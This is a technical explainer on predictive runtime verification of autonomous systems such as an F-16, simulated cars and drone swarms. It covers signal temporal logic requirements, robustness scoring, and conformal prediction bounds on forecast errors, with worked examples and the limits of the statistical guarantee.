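# Runtime verification of predicted trajectories in autonomous systems, with any predictor

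## What is checked at runtime, and what independence from the predictor means

Predictive runtime verification monitors an autonomous system, such as a car, drone or aircraft, while it operates and checks whether it is about to break a written safety requirement. A program called a verifier, or monitor, combines the record of what the system has done so far with a forecast of the next few seconds and tests the result against the requirement. The technique comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematics to check programs, and now uses forecasting methods from statistics and machine learning.

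### The aircraft example

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) has an example that introduces most of the vocabulary. A simulated F-16 flies a ground-avoidance manoeuvre and must not drop below 750 metres during the next 200 time steps, which is two seconds of flight at the simulation's rate of 100 steps a second.

The *state* of the aircraft at one step is the list of numbers that describe it at that moment, such as air speed, angle of attack, roll, pitch, yaw and altitude. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states over time. The check takes place at step 230, and the states up to that step are the *observed part* of the trajectory, or prefix. A *predictor* is any function that takes the observed part and returns forecasts of later states. Lindemann and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes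 a sequence one item at a time, and gave it only the past altitudes. Equations from flight mechanics or a straight line through the last few readings would also count as predictors.

The *horizon* is the number of future steps the forecast must cover to decide the requirement. It depends on the requirement and the current time. For the aircraft it is 200, because the two seconds start at the moment of the check. A predictor that reaches only 100 steps ahead is therefore useless for the aircraft check, however accurate it is. If a signal must instead stay between 0 and 3 from time 150 to time 250, the horizon is 150 steps at time 100 and 50 steps at time 200.

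### Most runs, and this run

Engineers can verify a system before they deploy it. They can check every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system (model checking), or sample many runs and estimate what share of them meets the requirement (statistical model checking). But even if they correctly estimate that 99% of runs are safe, they can't use that figure during a flight to tell whether it belongs to the other 1%.

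Runtime verification checks the run now under way. Lindemann and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten runs of a simple random system, which must stay in the band between 0 and 3 described above. Before the start, the probability of meeting this requirement is 0.5, which gives little indication of whether a given run will meet it. After 100 steps of a particular run, an LSTM's forecasts allow a more confident judgment of whether that run will stay in the band. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, recommends combining the two kinds of verification.

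### Why the observed part is seldom enough

Classical runtime verification uses no forecast. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart gave it three possible verdicts. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the observed execution would satisfy the requirement, false if every continuation would violate it, and inconclusive otherwise.

Applied to the aircraft, this rule is safe but nearly useless as a warning. As long as the altitude has stayed above 750, some imaginable continuations dip below that line and others don't, so the verdict is inconclusive. It becomes true only once all 200 steps have passed, and false only when the aircraft is already too low. When a requirement is that something must never happen, a monitor that considers every imaginable continuation can report a violation only once it has occurred.

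Once the verifier has 200 predicted altitudes to join to the observed ones, it can evaluate the requirement on the complete sequence without waiting for the two seconds to pass. The result may be wrong because it relies on altitudes that nobody has measured yet. *Two Ways to See the Future* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents two operators for handling future values in RTLola, a language for writing monitors. One extrapolates a future value immediately. The other delays the evaluation until the real value arrives, so its result is exact. In the paper's drone example, the extrapolating operator fits a second-degree polynomial to the last four altitude readings and evaluates the curve two seconds ahead. A monitor can use both operators to get an early estimate and check it later.

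### From formal models to learned forecasts

The first predictors in this field were formal models of the system. In the early 2010s, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, Leucker objected that the three-valued rule considers every imaginable continuation of a run, although the program can produce only some of them. If the monitor discards the impossible ones, more verdicts come out true or false. But at the start of a run nothing has been observed, so the monitor has to consider everything the program could do, which is the full model-checking problem that runtime verification was supposed to avoid. Leucker proposed using a coarser model that allows all the real runs and some impossible ones. It takes less computation to search but leaves more verdicts inconclusive.

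*Predictive Runtime Verification of Timed Properties* (Pinisetty and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to requirements that depend on the time between events. Its monitors use prior knowledge of the system to reach a verdict earlier, and can also report the earliest time a violation could occur. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) covers real-valued signals such as altitude, and also assumes a known model of the system's dynamics.

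Formal models are still used as predictors. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) monitors a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. When the rover reads a high radiation level, its design model allows only futures in which it returns to the entrance and aborts, so the verdict on "the mission will be completed" turns false before any abort has happened. This verdict holds only if the rover behaves as the model allows. If the rover does something that the model rules out, the monitor issues a separate rejection and stops predicting. A single such event can reveal a mismatch between a formal model and the rover, but a neural network that forecasts altitudes rules nothing out in this way, which is one reason why learned predictors need some other control on their errors.

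Often nobody has a trustworthy model. In *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee (2019) learned a Markov model from sampled runs, which is a finite set of states with a probability for each move between them. For every state, the method computes in advance the probability of satisfying or violating the requirement within a given number of steps, and stores it in a table. At runtime the monitor estimates the current state and looks up its probability. This is fast, but the table depends on both the predictor and the requirement, so changing either means recomputing it.

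In *Clairvoyant Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic*, Qin and Deshmukh (2021) forecast a signal from its own past values instead of modeling the system's states. They used ARMA and ARIMA, standard statistical models that compute each value from earlier values and random disturbances. From the fitted model they derived a joint probability distribution over all the forecast values, and from that the probability that the requirement holds. They state that the method does not apply where these models fit the data badly. An engineer could not replace the ARIMA model with an LSTM and keep the rest of the method, because an ordinary LSTM forecast does not include that joint distribution.

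Lindemann and colleagues kept the forecasting but no longer required the predictor to report its own uncertainty. Instead, they measured its errors on recorded runs and used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any predictor's past errors into a bound on its next error.

### Three meanings of "independent of the predictor"

"Independent of the predictor" may refer to any of three properties, and a verifier can have one without the others.

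In one sense, independence is a property of the interface, meaning that the verifier uses only the forecasts and not the predictor's weights, hidden layers or equations. RTLola's prediction operator is independent in this sense because it accepts any model that can be fitted to a few timestamped values and evaluated at a later time. But the operator returns a number without an estimate of its error. Accepting any predictor is convenient for the programmer, but it is not evidence that the verdict is right.

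Another kind of independence concerns the guarantee. The bound on the error holds for any predictor, provided that nobody alters the predictor after calibration begins. If the user chooses a failure probability of 5%, the error on a new run exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 5%, whether the forecasts come from a transformer or from straight-line extrapolation. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, states that for the guarantee to hold, the calibration cases and the later cases must come from the same pool. The 5% is an average over possible runs and possible sets of calibration data, not the risk of the run in progress, even though the forecast uses information specific to that run.

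Finally, the requirement can change without retraining the predictor. If the operator raises the minimum altitude from 750 to 900, the LSTM needs no retraining, because it learned to forecast altitudes without using the minimum. Lindemann and colleagues used one network in a simulated self-driving car for two requirements, one to stay near the centre of the lane and another to return there promptly after drifting away. They computed a new error bound for each requirement, which takes far less work than training. But a network that forecasts only altitude can't be used for a requirement about roll angle, and a longer time window may exceed the number of steps the network was built to forecast.

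Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, instead train a network to output the verdict, or the margin by which the system meets the requirement, directly from the current state. A slow checker first labels many example states, and the network learns to imitate it. The network is faster than the checker, especially when a state has many possible futures that a proper check would have to cover. Conformal prediction gives the method a statistical guarantee. But the labels are specific to one requirement, so a new requirement needs new labels and retraining.

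| Method | What the verifier needs from the predictor | Guarantee on the error | If the requirement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumeister and colleagues, extrapolating operator | forecast values | none | no retraining |
| Qin and Deshmukh | a joint distribution over the forecasts | only if the data fit an ARMA or ARIMA model | no retraining |
| Cairoli and colleagues | a predicted verdict or margin | for most predictors, if the data come from the same pool | new labels and retraining |
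| Lindemann and colleagues | forecast values | for any fixed predictor, if the data come from the same pool | no retraining, new error bound |

A verifier with all three properties is still more useful with some predictors than with others. Suppose a predictor ignores the observed part of the trajectory and returns the same safe altitudes on every flight. Its errors are large, but the calibrated bound grows to match them, so the guarantee still holds. The verifier would then give practically the same answer for every aircraft, which verification before deployment already provided. All of a runtime check's information about a particular flight comes from the observed part, mostly through the predictor.

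### From recorded flights to a verdict

The order of the work matters, because the guarantee depends on it. With the numbers of the F-16 study, it runs as follows.

1. Train the predictor. Lindemann and colleagues used 1,520 recorded trajectories to train the LSTM.
2. Fix it. From this point nobody changes the weights, the choice of inputs or any processing of the data on the way in. For the verifier, all of that is part of the predictor.
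3. Calibrate. This step used another 5,680 trajectories, none of which had played any part in training. The engineers cut each one at step 230, let the LSTM forecast the following 200 steps, and compare the forecast with what the recording shows. Each trajectory yields one number for how wrong the forecast was, the nonconformity score. From these scores and the chosen failure probability comes the error bound.
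4. Deploy the predictor, the requirement and the bound together. If one of them changes, the others may no longer match it.
5. Check. At step 230 of a new flight the predictor returns 200 altitudes. The verifier joins them to the observed part and computes a robustness score, which here is the distance between the lowest altitude and 750. If the score is larger than the error bound, the verifier confirms the requirement at the chosen failure probability.

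If the score is smaller, the verifier withholds confirmation. This does not necessarily mean that the forecast goes too low, because it may stay above 750 throughout but by too small a margin.

Keeping training data separate from calibration data is the easiest part to get wrong. A network tends to make smaller errors on trajectories it was trained on. If the calibration set includes some of these, the measured errors and the bound will be too small, and no later step would reveal the mistake.

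### Checking the forecast, not the network

This procedure does not verify the LSTM itself. In a separate line of research, people try to prove, for instance, that a network's output stays within a certain range for all inputs within another. Lindemann and colleagues accordingly treat verifying a learned component and verifying the whole system as different objectives in their survey. A proof about the network describes it as a mathematical function and does not compare its forecasts with where aircraft actually went, so the proof could be flawless for an LSTM that forecasts altitudes badly. Calibration makes that comparison on recorded flights, but it does not explain the network's errors.

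*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) makes the same distinction for large language models inside autonomous systems. Their internal reasoning is too opaque to verify before deployment, but a monitor can still check their observable behaviour against a safety constraint. For the aircraft, the constraint applies to the altitude over the next two seconds, and the verdict depends on the LSTM only through the 200 numbers it returns.

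## Writing the safety requirement as a formula and scoring a trajectory

To check 200 predicted altitudes against a requirement, a computer needs to know the required height and when it applies. "Keep a safe height" specifies neither. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing requirements about real-valued signals, such as altitude or speed, over stated time intervals. Given an STL formula and a complete trajectory, a program can calculate whether the trajectory meets the requirement and by what margin, called the robustness score.

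### The parts of a formula and their scores

The smallest part of a formula is a predicate, which tests whether a function h of the state is zero or more at one time step. For the aircraft, h is the altitude minus 750.

"Not", "and" and "until" build larger formulas from predicates. "A until B" over an interval means that B comes true at some step in the interval and that A holds up to then. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually B" means "true until B", "always A" means that "not A" never comes true in the interval, and "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Papers usually write "always" as G and "eventually" as F, so the aircraft requirement is G[0,200](altitude ≥ 750). The interval is measured in steps from τ0, when the requirement takes effect.

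Lindemann and colleagues use the standard rules for the score, which start from the predicates and work outwards:

| Formula | Score at step τ |
|---|---|
| predicate | the value of h at τ |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A over [a, b] | the smallest score of A from τ + a to τ + b |
| eventually A over [a, b] | the largest score of A from τ + a to τ + b |
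| A until B over [a, b] | for each step s from τ + a to τ + b, the smaller of B's score at s and A's lowest score before s; then the largest of these results |

"And" and "always" take the minimum score because a single failure makes them false. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because a single success makes them true. The trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. A score of zero could mean either. For example, at an altitude of 750, both "altitude ≥ 750" and its negation score zero, although only the first is true.

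Definitions of "until" vary slightly. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) requires A to hold from the starting step, whereas Lindemann and colleagues begin one step later. Two monitoring tools can therefore give different answers for the same formula and trajectory, so it helps to check which definition a tool uses.

### Scoring six altitudes

A shortened aircraft requirement, G[0,5](altitude ≥ 750), covers six altitudes. If it took effect two steps ago, three of them are measurements and three are forecasts.

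| Step | τ0 | τ0 + 1 | τ0 + 2 | τ0 + 3 | τ0 + 4 | τ0 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | observed | observed | observed | forecast | forecast | forecast |
| Altitude (m) | 812 | 798 | 779 | 764 | 771 | 790 |
| Altitude − 750 | 62 | 48 | 29 | 14 | 21 | 40 |

The score is the smallest margin, 14 metres, so the joined trajectory satisfies the requirement. If the fourth altitude were 745, the score would be −5, no matter how high the other five were. Level flight at 764 would also score 14, because the score depends only on the lowest point.

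The lowest altitude here is a forecast. If the true altitude at that step is 20 metres lower, the aircraft violates the requirement, but the same error at the last step doesn't change the score. The effect of a forecasting error therefore depends on the step at which it occurs.

### Formula length and the horizon

The formula length L is the number of steps after τ0 that a trajectory must cover to decide the formula. A predicate has length 0. "Not" leaves the length unchanged, and "and" has the length of its longer part. "Always", "eventually" and "until" add the upper end of their time interval to the length of whatever they contain. The horizon is H = τ0 + L − t, where t is the current step.

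For the six altitudes, L is 5 and τ0 is t − 2, so H is 3. For the F-16, τ0 equals t, so H and L are both 200. If H is zero or less, the observed part of the trajectory already determines whether the formula holds. Lindemann and colleagues also allow operators that look backwards, such as "since", which don't add to the length.

When one time interval in a formula is nested inside another, their lengths add up to the length of trajectory needed to score it. Suppose every alarm in the next 60 seconds must get a response within 10 seconds. The trajectory must then cover 70 seconds, because the response to an alarm at 60 seconds can come as late as 70. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) computes the time range that matters for each part of a formula separately. In this example, alarms matter for 60 seconds and responses for 70, so the predictor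 need not forecast alarms beyond 60 seconds.

### Scoring a response rule

One of the two requirements for the simulated car of Lindemann and colleagues is a response rule. Whenever the lane error, which is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, reaches 1.25, a 5-second phase with an error of at most 1.25 must begin within 5 seconds. At a single moment, the rule reads:

(lane error ≥ 1.25) → F[0,5] G[0,5](lane error ≤ 1.25)

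An outer "always" applies it throughout the drive. Suppose that a car drifts and comes back, with one reading a second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane error | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 − error | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

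The inner "always" takes the smallest margin in each 5-second phase. Phases that begin at second 0 or 1 score −0.35, and those that begin at seconds 2, 3, 4 and 5 score −0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25. "Eventually" takes the largest of these scores, 0.30. The arrow means "not A, or B", so the score at second 0 is the larger of 0.30 and the score of "not A", which is −0.20. The result is 0.30, so the car meets the requirement at that moment. The outer "always" repeats the calculation for every other moment of the drive and takes the smallest result.

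While the car is near the centre of the lane, "not A" has a positive score by itself. A lane error of 0.50 gives a score of 0.75, so the rule holds at that moment whatever happens next.

The score measures distance but not lateness. If the error is still 1.30 at second 5 and small from then on, the best phase scores −0.05 whether the car needed another fifth of a second or nearly a full second. Lindemann and colleagues mention other scores that measure the margin in time.

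Response rules can also keep measured and predicted states apart. In *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, Ulus (2026) writes each rule as a condition on the past paired with a requirement on the future. The monitor checks the condition on the observed states and the requirement on each predicted continuation, so forecasting errors can't affect its judgment of whether the car has drifted. To catch a drift that exists only in the forecast, the engineer has to put the whole rule in the future requirement.

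### Why worst-case reasoning needs formulas without "not"

If each future altitude is known only to lie within some distance of its forecast, the verifier has to score the worst case. For example, if the forecast is 764 and the true altitude lies between 744 and 784, the worst score for "altitude ≥ 750" is 744 − 750 = −6.

Now suppose a drone has to stay below 750 metres, and an engineer writes this as "not (altitude ≥ 750)". The rule for "not" changes the score from −6 to +6, so the drone appears safe, but at 784 metres it would be 34 metres too high. The error arises because −6 is a lower limit on the original score, which makes +6 an upper limit on the new one. Lindemann and colleagues therefore require a formula without negations, known as positive normal form, for their worst-case calculation.

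Any STL formula can be rewritten without negation. "Not always A" becomes "eventually not A", and "not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B", until each "not" stands directly before a predicate. A new predicate with the opposite sign then replaces each negated one. For the ceiling, h becomes 750 minus the altitude, and its worst value is correctly −34. In the lane rule, "not (lane error ≥ 1.25)" becomes "lane error ≤ 1.25", which differs only when the error is exactly 1.25. The usual definitions of "or" and "always" contain "not", so instead of defining them as abbreviations, the negation-free language includes them as operators with their own score rules.

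The rewriting is necessary only because the calculation keeps a single limit on the score. Zhang and colleagues keep both the lower and upper limits. In the ceiling example, the score for "altitude ≥ 750" ranges from −6 to 34, so the score for its negation ranges from −34 to 6, and the lower limit is correct without rewriting.

### Verdicts on an incomplete trajectory

The observed part of a trajectory limits its score even without forecasts. Deshmukh and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest scores that any continuation could produce. In the six-altitude example, the smallest measured margin is 29, so no continuation can score higher. If the altitude can't be negative, the score can't fall below −750. The verdict is inconclusive because the range from −750 to 29 includes both positive and negative scores. It becomes true once the whole range is positive and false once the whole range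 is negative. Classical runtime verification has the same three verdicts, but this method also gives a margin.

The forecast gives one value in this range, 14 in the example. Deshmukh and colleagues used the range to stop simulations as soon as the verdict was final. In most of their experiments this saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time, and the monitor added less than 1% to the running time.

The range of possible scores can only shrink as data arrive, so after a violation the monitor's output may not show later recoveries or new violations. Zhang and colleagues describe a vehicle that must keep its speed below 10 from time 0 to time 100. It exceeds the limit at time 20, and by time 30 the highest possible score has dropped to −5, where it stays. The vehicle slows to below the limit at time 35 and exceeds it again between 40 and 45, but the output shows neither event. Their alternative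 monitor reports at each instant whether the current value contributes to the violation. Another remedy is to check a short requirement afresh at every step, as in the two-second altitude check.

Some requirements can never be decided from a finite record. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of an event that must always occur again at some later time. The event might or might not recur after the record ends. Formulas with bounded intervals avoid this problem, because at most L steps of the trajectory are needed to decide them.

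### Drone swarms and traffic law

"Always" and "eventually" range over time, but a requirement for a drone swarm may concern which drones can contact each other at a given moment. Spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL) adds operators for routes through a network whose links can change. "Reach" and "escape" both require a route along which some condition holds. *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) explains that reach measures distance along the route, while escape uses the shortest distance between the route's two ends. "Somewhere" and "everywhere" are derived from reach and are the spatial counterparts of "eventually" and "always".

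Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, simulate a swarm with an observer on the ground who can contact only drones below 50 metres. Higher drones have to relay their messages, which takes a time equal to 0.2 times the distance. The requirement for a given drone is that there is always a drone at or below 50 metres somewhere within a communication time of 6, which permits a relay route of up to 30 metres.

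The scores are computed as in STL, and "somewhere" takes the maximum over the drones within reach. In a smaller example with four robots, Zhao and colleagues require that each robot always has a robot within two links whose second coordinate is at least 1.5. One robot scores 0.5, and another scores −1.5 because at one step the highest second coordinate within its reach is 0.

STREL can also be necessary for a single aircraft. Schirmer uses it to require that an emergency landing site is always within a kilometre. Schirmer also concludes that no existing language covers every kind of requirement. For example, RTLola suits averages and counts, while mission-time linear temporal logic suits true-or-false readings over whole numbers of time steps.

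Traffic law is worded too loosely for calculation. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translated rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. That logic can express the order of events but not how long something lasts. For rules with durations, *TR2MTL* (2024) recommends STL or metric temporal logic, a related language with time limits.

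Writing the German rule on safe distance as a formula takes a lot of interpretation. The rule requires a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In the formal version that *SanDRA* (2025) uses, the distance depends on the reaction time of the car behind. At 30 metres a second, an extra half second of reaction time adds 15 metres. The word "generally" also allows exceptions, which the formula must either list or drop.

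Rules that are clear individually can still conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating each rule into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, and running several automata together to find conflicts. A monitor that checks two incompatible rules would raise an alarm whatever the car did.

### How a requirement goes wrong

Calibration can't reveal a badly written formula, because it uses the same formula to score each forecast and the matching recording, then compares the two scores. Lindemann and colleagues give the F-16's altitude in metres, while Zhao and colleagues use feet in their F-16 example. Suppose an engineer feeds altitudes in feet into the formula with the 750-metre threshold. An aircraft at 1,000 feet then scores +250, although it is at 305 metres, which is 445 metres too low. If the forecasts are accurate,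 the measured errors are small despite the wrong units.

Units of time need the same care. Lindemann and colleagues tested two lane-keeping controllers with different sampling times, so "5 seconds" is a different number of steps for each.

A subtler error is to take the minimum of margins measured in different units. Suppose an aircraft has 14 metres to spare in altitude and 0.3 radians in roll angle. The score of "altitude and roll are both safe" is 0.3, the smaller number. If roll is measured in degrees instead, its margin is about 17 and the score becomes 14. The trajectory counts as safe either way, but the verifier compares the score with an error bound, and the score now depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

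Using the same unit for every quantity doesn't always make the scores comparable. Zhao and colleagues combine a drone's height, its distance from obstacles and its progress towards a goal in one formula. All three are lengths, yet a drone that stops 2 metres short of the goal gets the same −2 as one that comes 2 metres too close to an obstacle. Dividing each h by a margin that matters in practice makes the sizes comparable without changing the signs. *ScenicRules* (2026) keeps the objectives separate and adds up the weights of those violated. A collision counts 8 and too little clearance on the right counts 1, so a drive with both has an error value of 9. This preserves priorities, but the total does not show how close the car came to breaking a rule.

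A threshold has to leave room for recovery and for whatever the aircraft does between two samples. If 750 metres were the height of the terrain, the first violation would be a crash. But a monitor that raises an alarm at every momentary crossing soon becomes a nuisance. Schirmer cites aviation guidance that monitors should tolerate short anomalies, such as a jump in a GPS position, when they pose no hazard. In STL, G F[0,3](altitude ≥ 750) accepts drops below 750 metres that last up to three steps. For ground avoidance, accepting such drops is reasonable only if the threshold is well above the terrain.

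Finally, a formula's time interval can extend beyond any useful forecast. The lane rule applies from second 10 to infinity, although the method of Lindemann and colleagues assumes bounded intervals. In their simulations the interval ends when the drive does, but a deployed monitor needs an explicit end. Ulus puts the prediction horizons of modern autonomous systems at up to 30 seconds.

A forecast that is too short may go unnoticed, because "always" in Ulus's logic covers only the states in the forecast. For example, 100 safe altitudes satisfy "always above 750" even if the aircraft would drop below 750 at step 150. Comparing the forecast's length with H before scoring prevents this. A requirement for a whole flight can instead be rewritten to cover a short window that restarts at every step, provided the window gives enough warning to act, which means at least three seconds for an aircraft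 that needs three seconds to pull up.

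## Correcting the predicted score with measured prediction errors

In the six-altitude example, the aircraft is predicted to stay at least 14 metres above the minimum. If the predictor is seldom more than 5 metres off, the aircraft is probably safe, but if errors of 20 metres are common, a 14-metre margin is too small to rely on. The calibration flights show how large the errors usually are.

### Where the next error ranks

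Suppose there are K calibration flights with one error each. The flight in progress also has an error, R, which is unknown until the flight ends. Conformal prediction assumes that these K + 1 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent flights of the same aircraft under the same conditions meet this assumption.

If someone sorted all K + 1 errors, R would be equally likely to land in any position. With 99 calibration flights there are 100 errors, so R is among the 95 smallest with a probability of 95%. In general, it is among the p smallest with a probability of p/(K + 1). This has to be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability, so the smallest suitable p is

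p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The ranking includes R, which is unknown, but the bound has to be computed from the recorded errors alone. Let C be the p-th smallest of the K recorded errors. R is at most C exactly when fewer than p recorded errors are smaller than R, which is also exactly when R is among the p smallest of all K + 1 errors. Both events therefore have the same probability, which is at least 1 − δ.

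The proof doesn't depend on how the predictor works. Ties between errors can only raise the probability. Without ties, it is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1), as Lindemann and colleagues note in their survey, so C is hardly larger than it needs to be.

The calibration set must contain at least (1 − δ)/δ flights, which is 19 for a failure probability of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer flights, p is larger than K, no recorded error is large enough to serve as the bound, and C is infinite. At the minimum size, C is the largest recorded error.

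The full name of this procedure is split conformal prediction, because it splits the data into a training set and a calibration set. An older variant, full conformal prediction, needs no split but retrains the predictor for every candidate outcome, which is far too slow for a monitor.

### The direct method

The proof works for any definition of the error. An engineer could measure how far each future state is from its forecast, which shows where a problem lies but usually gives a more cautious verdict. The direct method of Lindemann and colleagues compares two robustness scores instead:

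error = predicted score − true score

The error is positive if the forecast was too optimistic and negative if it was too pessimistic. The sign matters because only an overly optimistic forecast can lead the verifier to confirm a requirement that the aircraft then violates. If the forecast puts the lowest altitude 40 metres too low, the error is −40, which doesn't raise C. Forecast mistakes that leave the score unchanged give an error of zero.

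With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than C, and so

true score ≥ predicted score − C

The verifier passes a run when its predicted score exceeds C, because the right-hand side is then positive and the requirement holds. A run can pass and still violate the requirement only if its error is larger than C, which happens with probability at most δ.

For 99 calibration flights and a failure probability of 5%, p is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95. Suppose the six largest errors are these:

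| Rank | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (m) | 20 | 22 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 60 |

C is 22 metres. If the lowest altitude in the forecast is 780 metres, the predicted score is 30 and the flight passes, with an estimated margin of at least 8 metres. If the lowest altitude is 765, the score is 15 and the lower limit on the true score is −7, so the verifier gives no verdict.

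C would still be 22 if the largest error were 600 metres instead of 60. C limits how often the error exceeds a certain size, but not how large the error is when it does.

C can also be negative. If a predictor nearly always puts the lowest altitude about 50 metres too low, C might be −40. A predicted score of −30 would then pass even though the forecast itself breaks the requirement, because the recorded errors show that the true score is probably at least 10.

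### Confirming a violation

A flight with a predicted score of 15 gets no verdict, although it may well be safe. Even a predicted score of −100 gets no verdict from this check, because C limits only how far the predicted score is likely to exceed the true score. The true score could still be much higher than predicted.

To confirm violations, the verifier can run a second check on the negated formula, "the aircraft does not stay above 750". Negation reverses the sign of both scores, so the error is now the true score minus the predicted score. The engineers reverse the signs of the same 99 differences and sort them again. Suppose the 95th smallest is now 18. A predicted score below −18 then confirms a violation, a score above 22 confirms that the flight is safe, and a score between these values gets no verdict.

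Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of failing, so the chance of a wrong verdict of either kind is at most 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the engineers can allow 2.5% for each check. For the first check, p then rises to 98 and C to 38 metres, so a flight with a predicted score of 30 no longer passes. Lindemann and colleagues monitored only the original formula, so their experiments don't show how often a second check would settle the open cases.

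### Tests on the aircraft and a simulated car

For the F-16, with 5,680 calibration flights and a failure probability of 5%, C is the 5,397th smallest error. Lindemann and colleagues then tested C on 100 new flights, and the error was at most C in 96 of them.

The other tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car follows a long 180-degree left turn while random noise disturbs its controls. One neural controller had learned to steer by imitation. The other used a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps the car within a safe set of states. It had learned this function from expert demonstrations. Each controller drove 1,000 times, with 700 runs used to train the LSTM, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. One requirement was that the lane error not exceed 2.25 after the first 10 seconds. The other was the response rule, which requires the car to return promptly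 after drifting.

| Test | Calibration runs | Error at most C, of 100 | Passed but violated, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, minimum altitude | 5,680 | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, lane limit | 200 | 95 | 1 |
| Imitation controller, response rule | 200 | 98 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, lane limit | 200 | 95 | 0 |
| Barrier controller, response rule | 200 | 92 | 2 |

The last column is well within the 5% allowed, but it doesn't show what share of passed runs went wrong, because the paper doesn't state how many runs passed. The paper reports the reverse figure, for example that in 100 of 100 flights "passing implies satisfying the requirement". A run that doesn't pass counts as a success whatever happens to it, so a verifier that never passed anything would also reach 100 out of 100.

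For the lane limit, C was smaller with the barrier controller. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that this controller's lane error varies less from run to run, which may have made the error easier for the LSTM to learn.

In their later survey, Lindemann and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times on an F-16, each time with 700 new calibration flights. The requirement set a minimum altitude of 100 feet and a speed limit that applied below 300 feet. The error stayed within the bound in 93.4% of the trials. This is slightly low but compatible with 95%, because chance typically moves the figure by about one percentage point over 500 trials.

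### Why one test reached only 92

With the barrier controller, the bound for the response rule held in 92 runs rather than 95. This is consistent with the 95% guarantee, which is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs. Once the engineers have calibrated, C is fixed, and its coverage can differ from 95%. If the 200 calibration runs happened to include few bad forecasts, C is too small and its coverage will be below 95% for as long as the verifier uses it.

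If the errors vary continuously, the distribution of the coverage is known. Each error's percentile among all the errors the system could produce is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 100%, and the coverage is the percentile of C. Since C is the p-th smallest of the K calibration errors, the coverage is distributed like the p-th smallest of K uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and K + 1 − p. For the car, these parameters are 191 and 10, so the coverage averages 95.0% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With the F-16's 5,680 calibration flights, the standard deviation is only 0.3 percentage points.

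A test on 100 runs adds its own chance variation. Together, the two sources of variation produce a count of 92 or lower in about one experiment in six, so one such result among four driving tests is not surprising.

A user who has only one calibration set may want assurance about that set. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives a simple correction, which raises the level 1 − δ by

√(ln(1/β) / 2K)

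where β is the accepted chance that the calibration set is a misleading one. If β is 5%, this adds 1.6 percentage points for the F-16, and C becomes the 5,490th smallest error instead of the 5,397th. For the car it adds 8.7 points, which takes the level above 100% and makes C infinite. Using the Beta distribution itself wastes less. With 200 calibration runs, it is enough to take the 196th smallest error instead of the 191st.

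### What share of the passed runs may violate

More calibration data reduces this variation, but it doesn't remove a more serious limit. The 5% is a share of all runs, while an operator acts on the runs that passed. The theorem of Lindemann and colleagues states that the requirement holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the predicted score exceeds C. As a claim about passed runs this would be wrong, and a footnote in the paper explains that its probabilities are unconditional. What the proof establishes is that a run both passes and violates the requirement with a probability of at most δ. Dividing by the probability of passing gives the share among passed runs:

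P(violates, given that it passed) = P(passes and violates) / P(passes) ≤ δ / P(passes)

If the failure probability is 5% and 20% of runs pass, the limit is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The limit rises to 50% if 10% of runs pass, and to 100% if 5% pass, which makes the guarantee uninformative.

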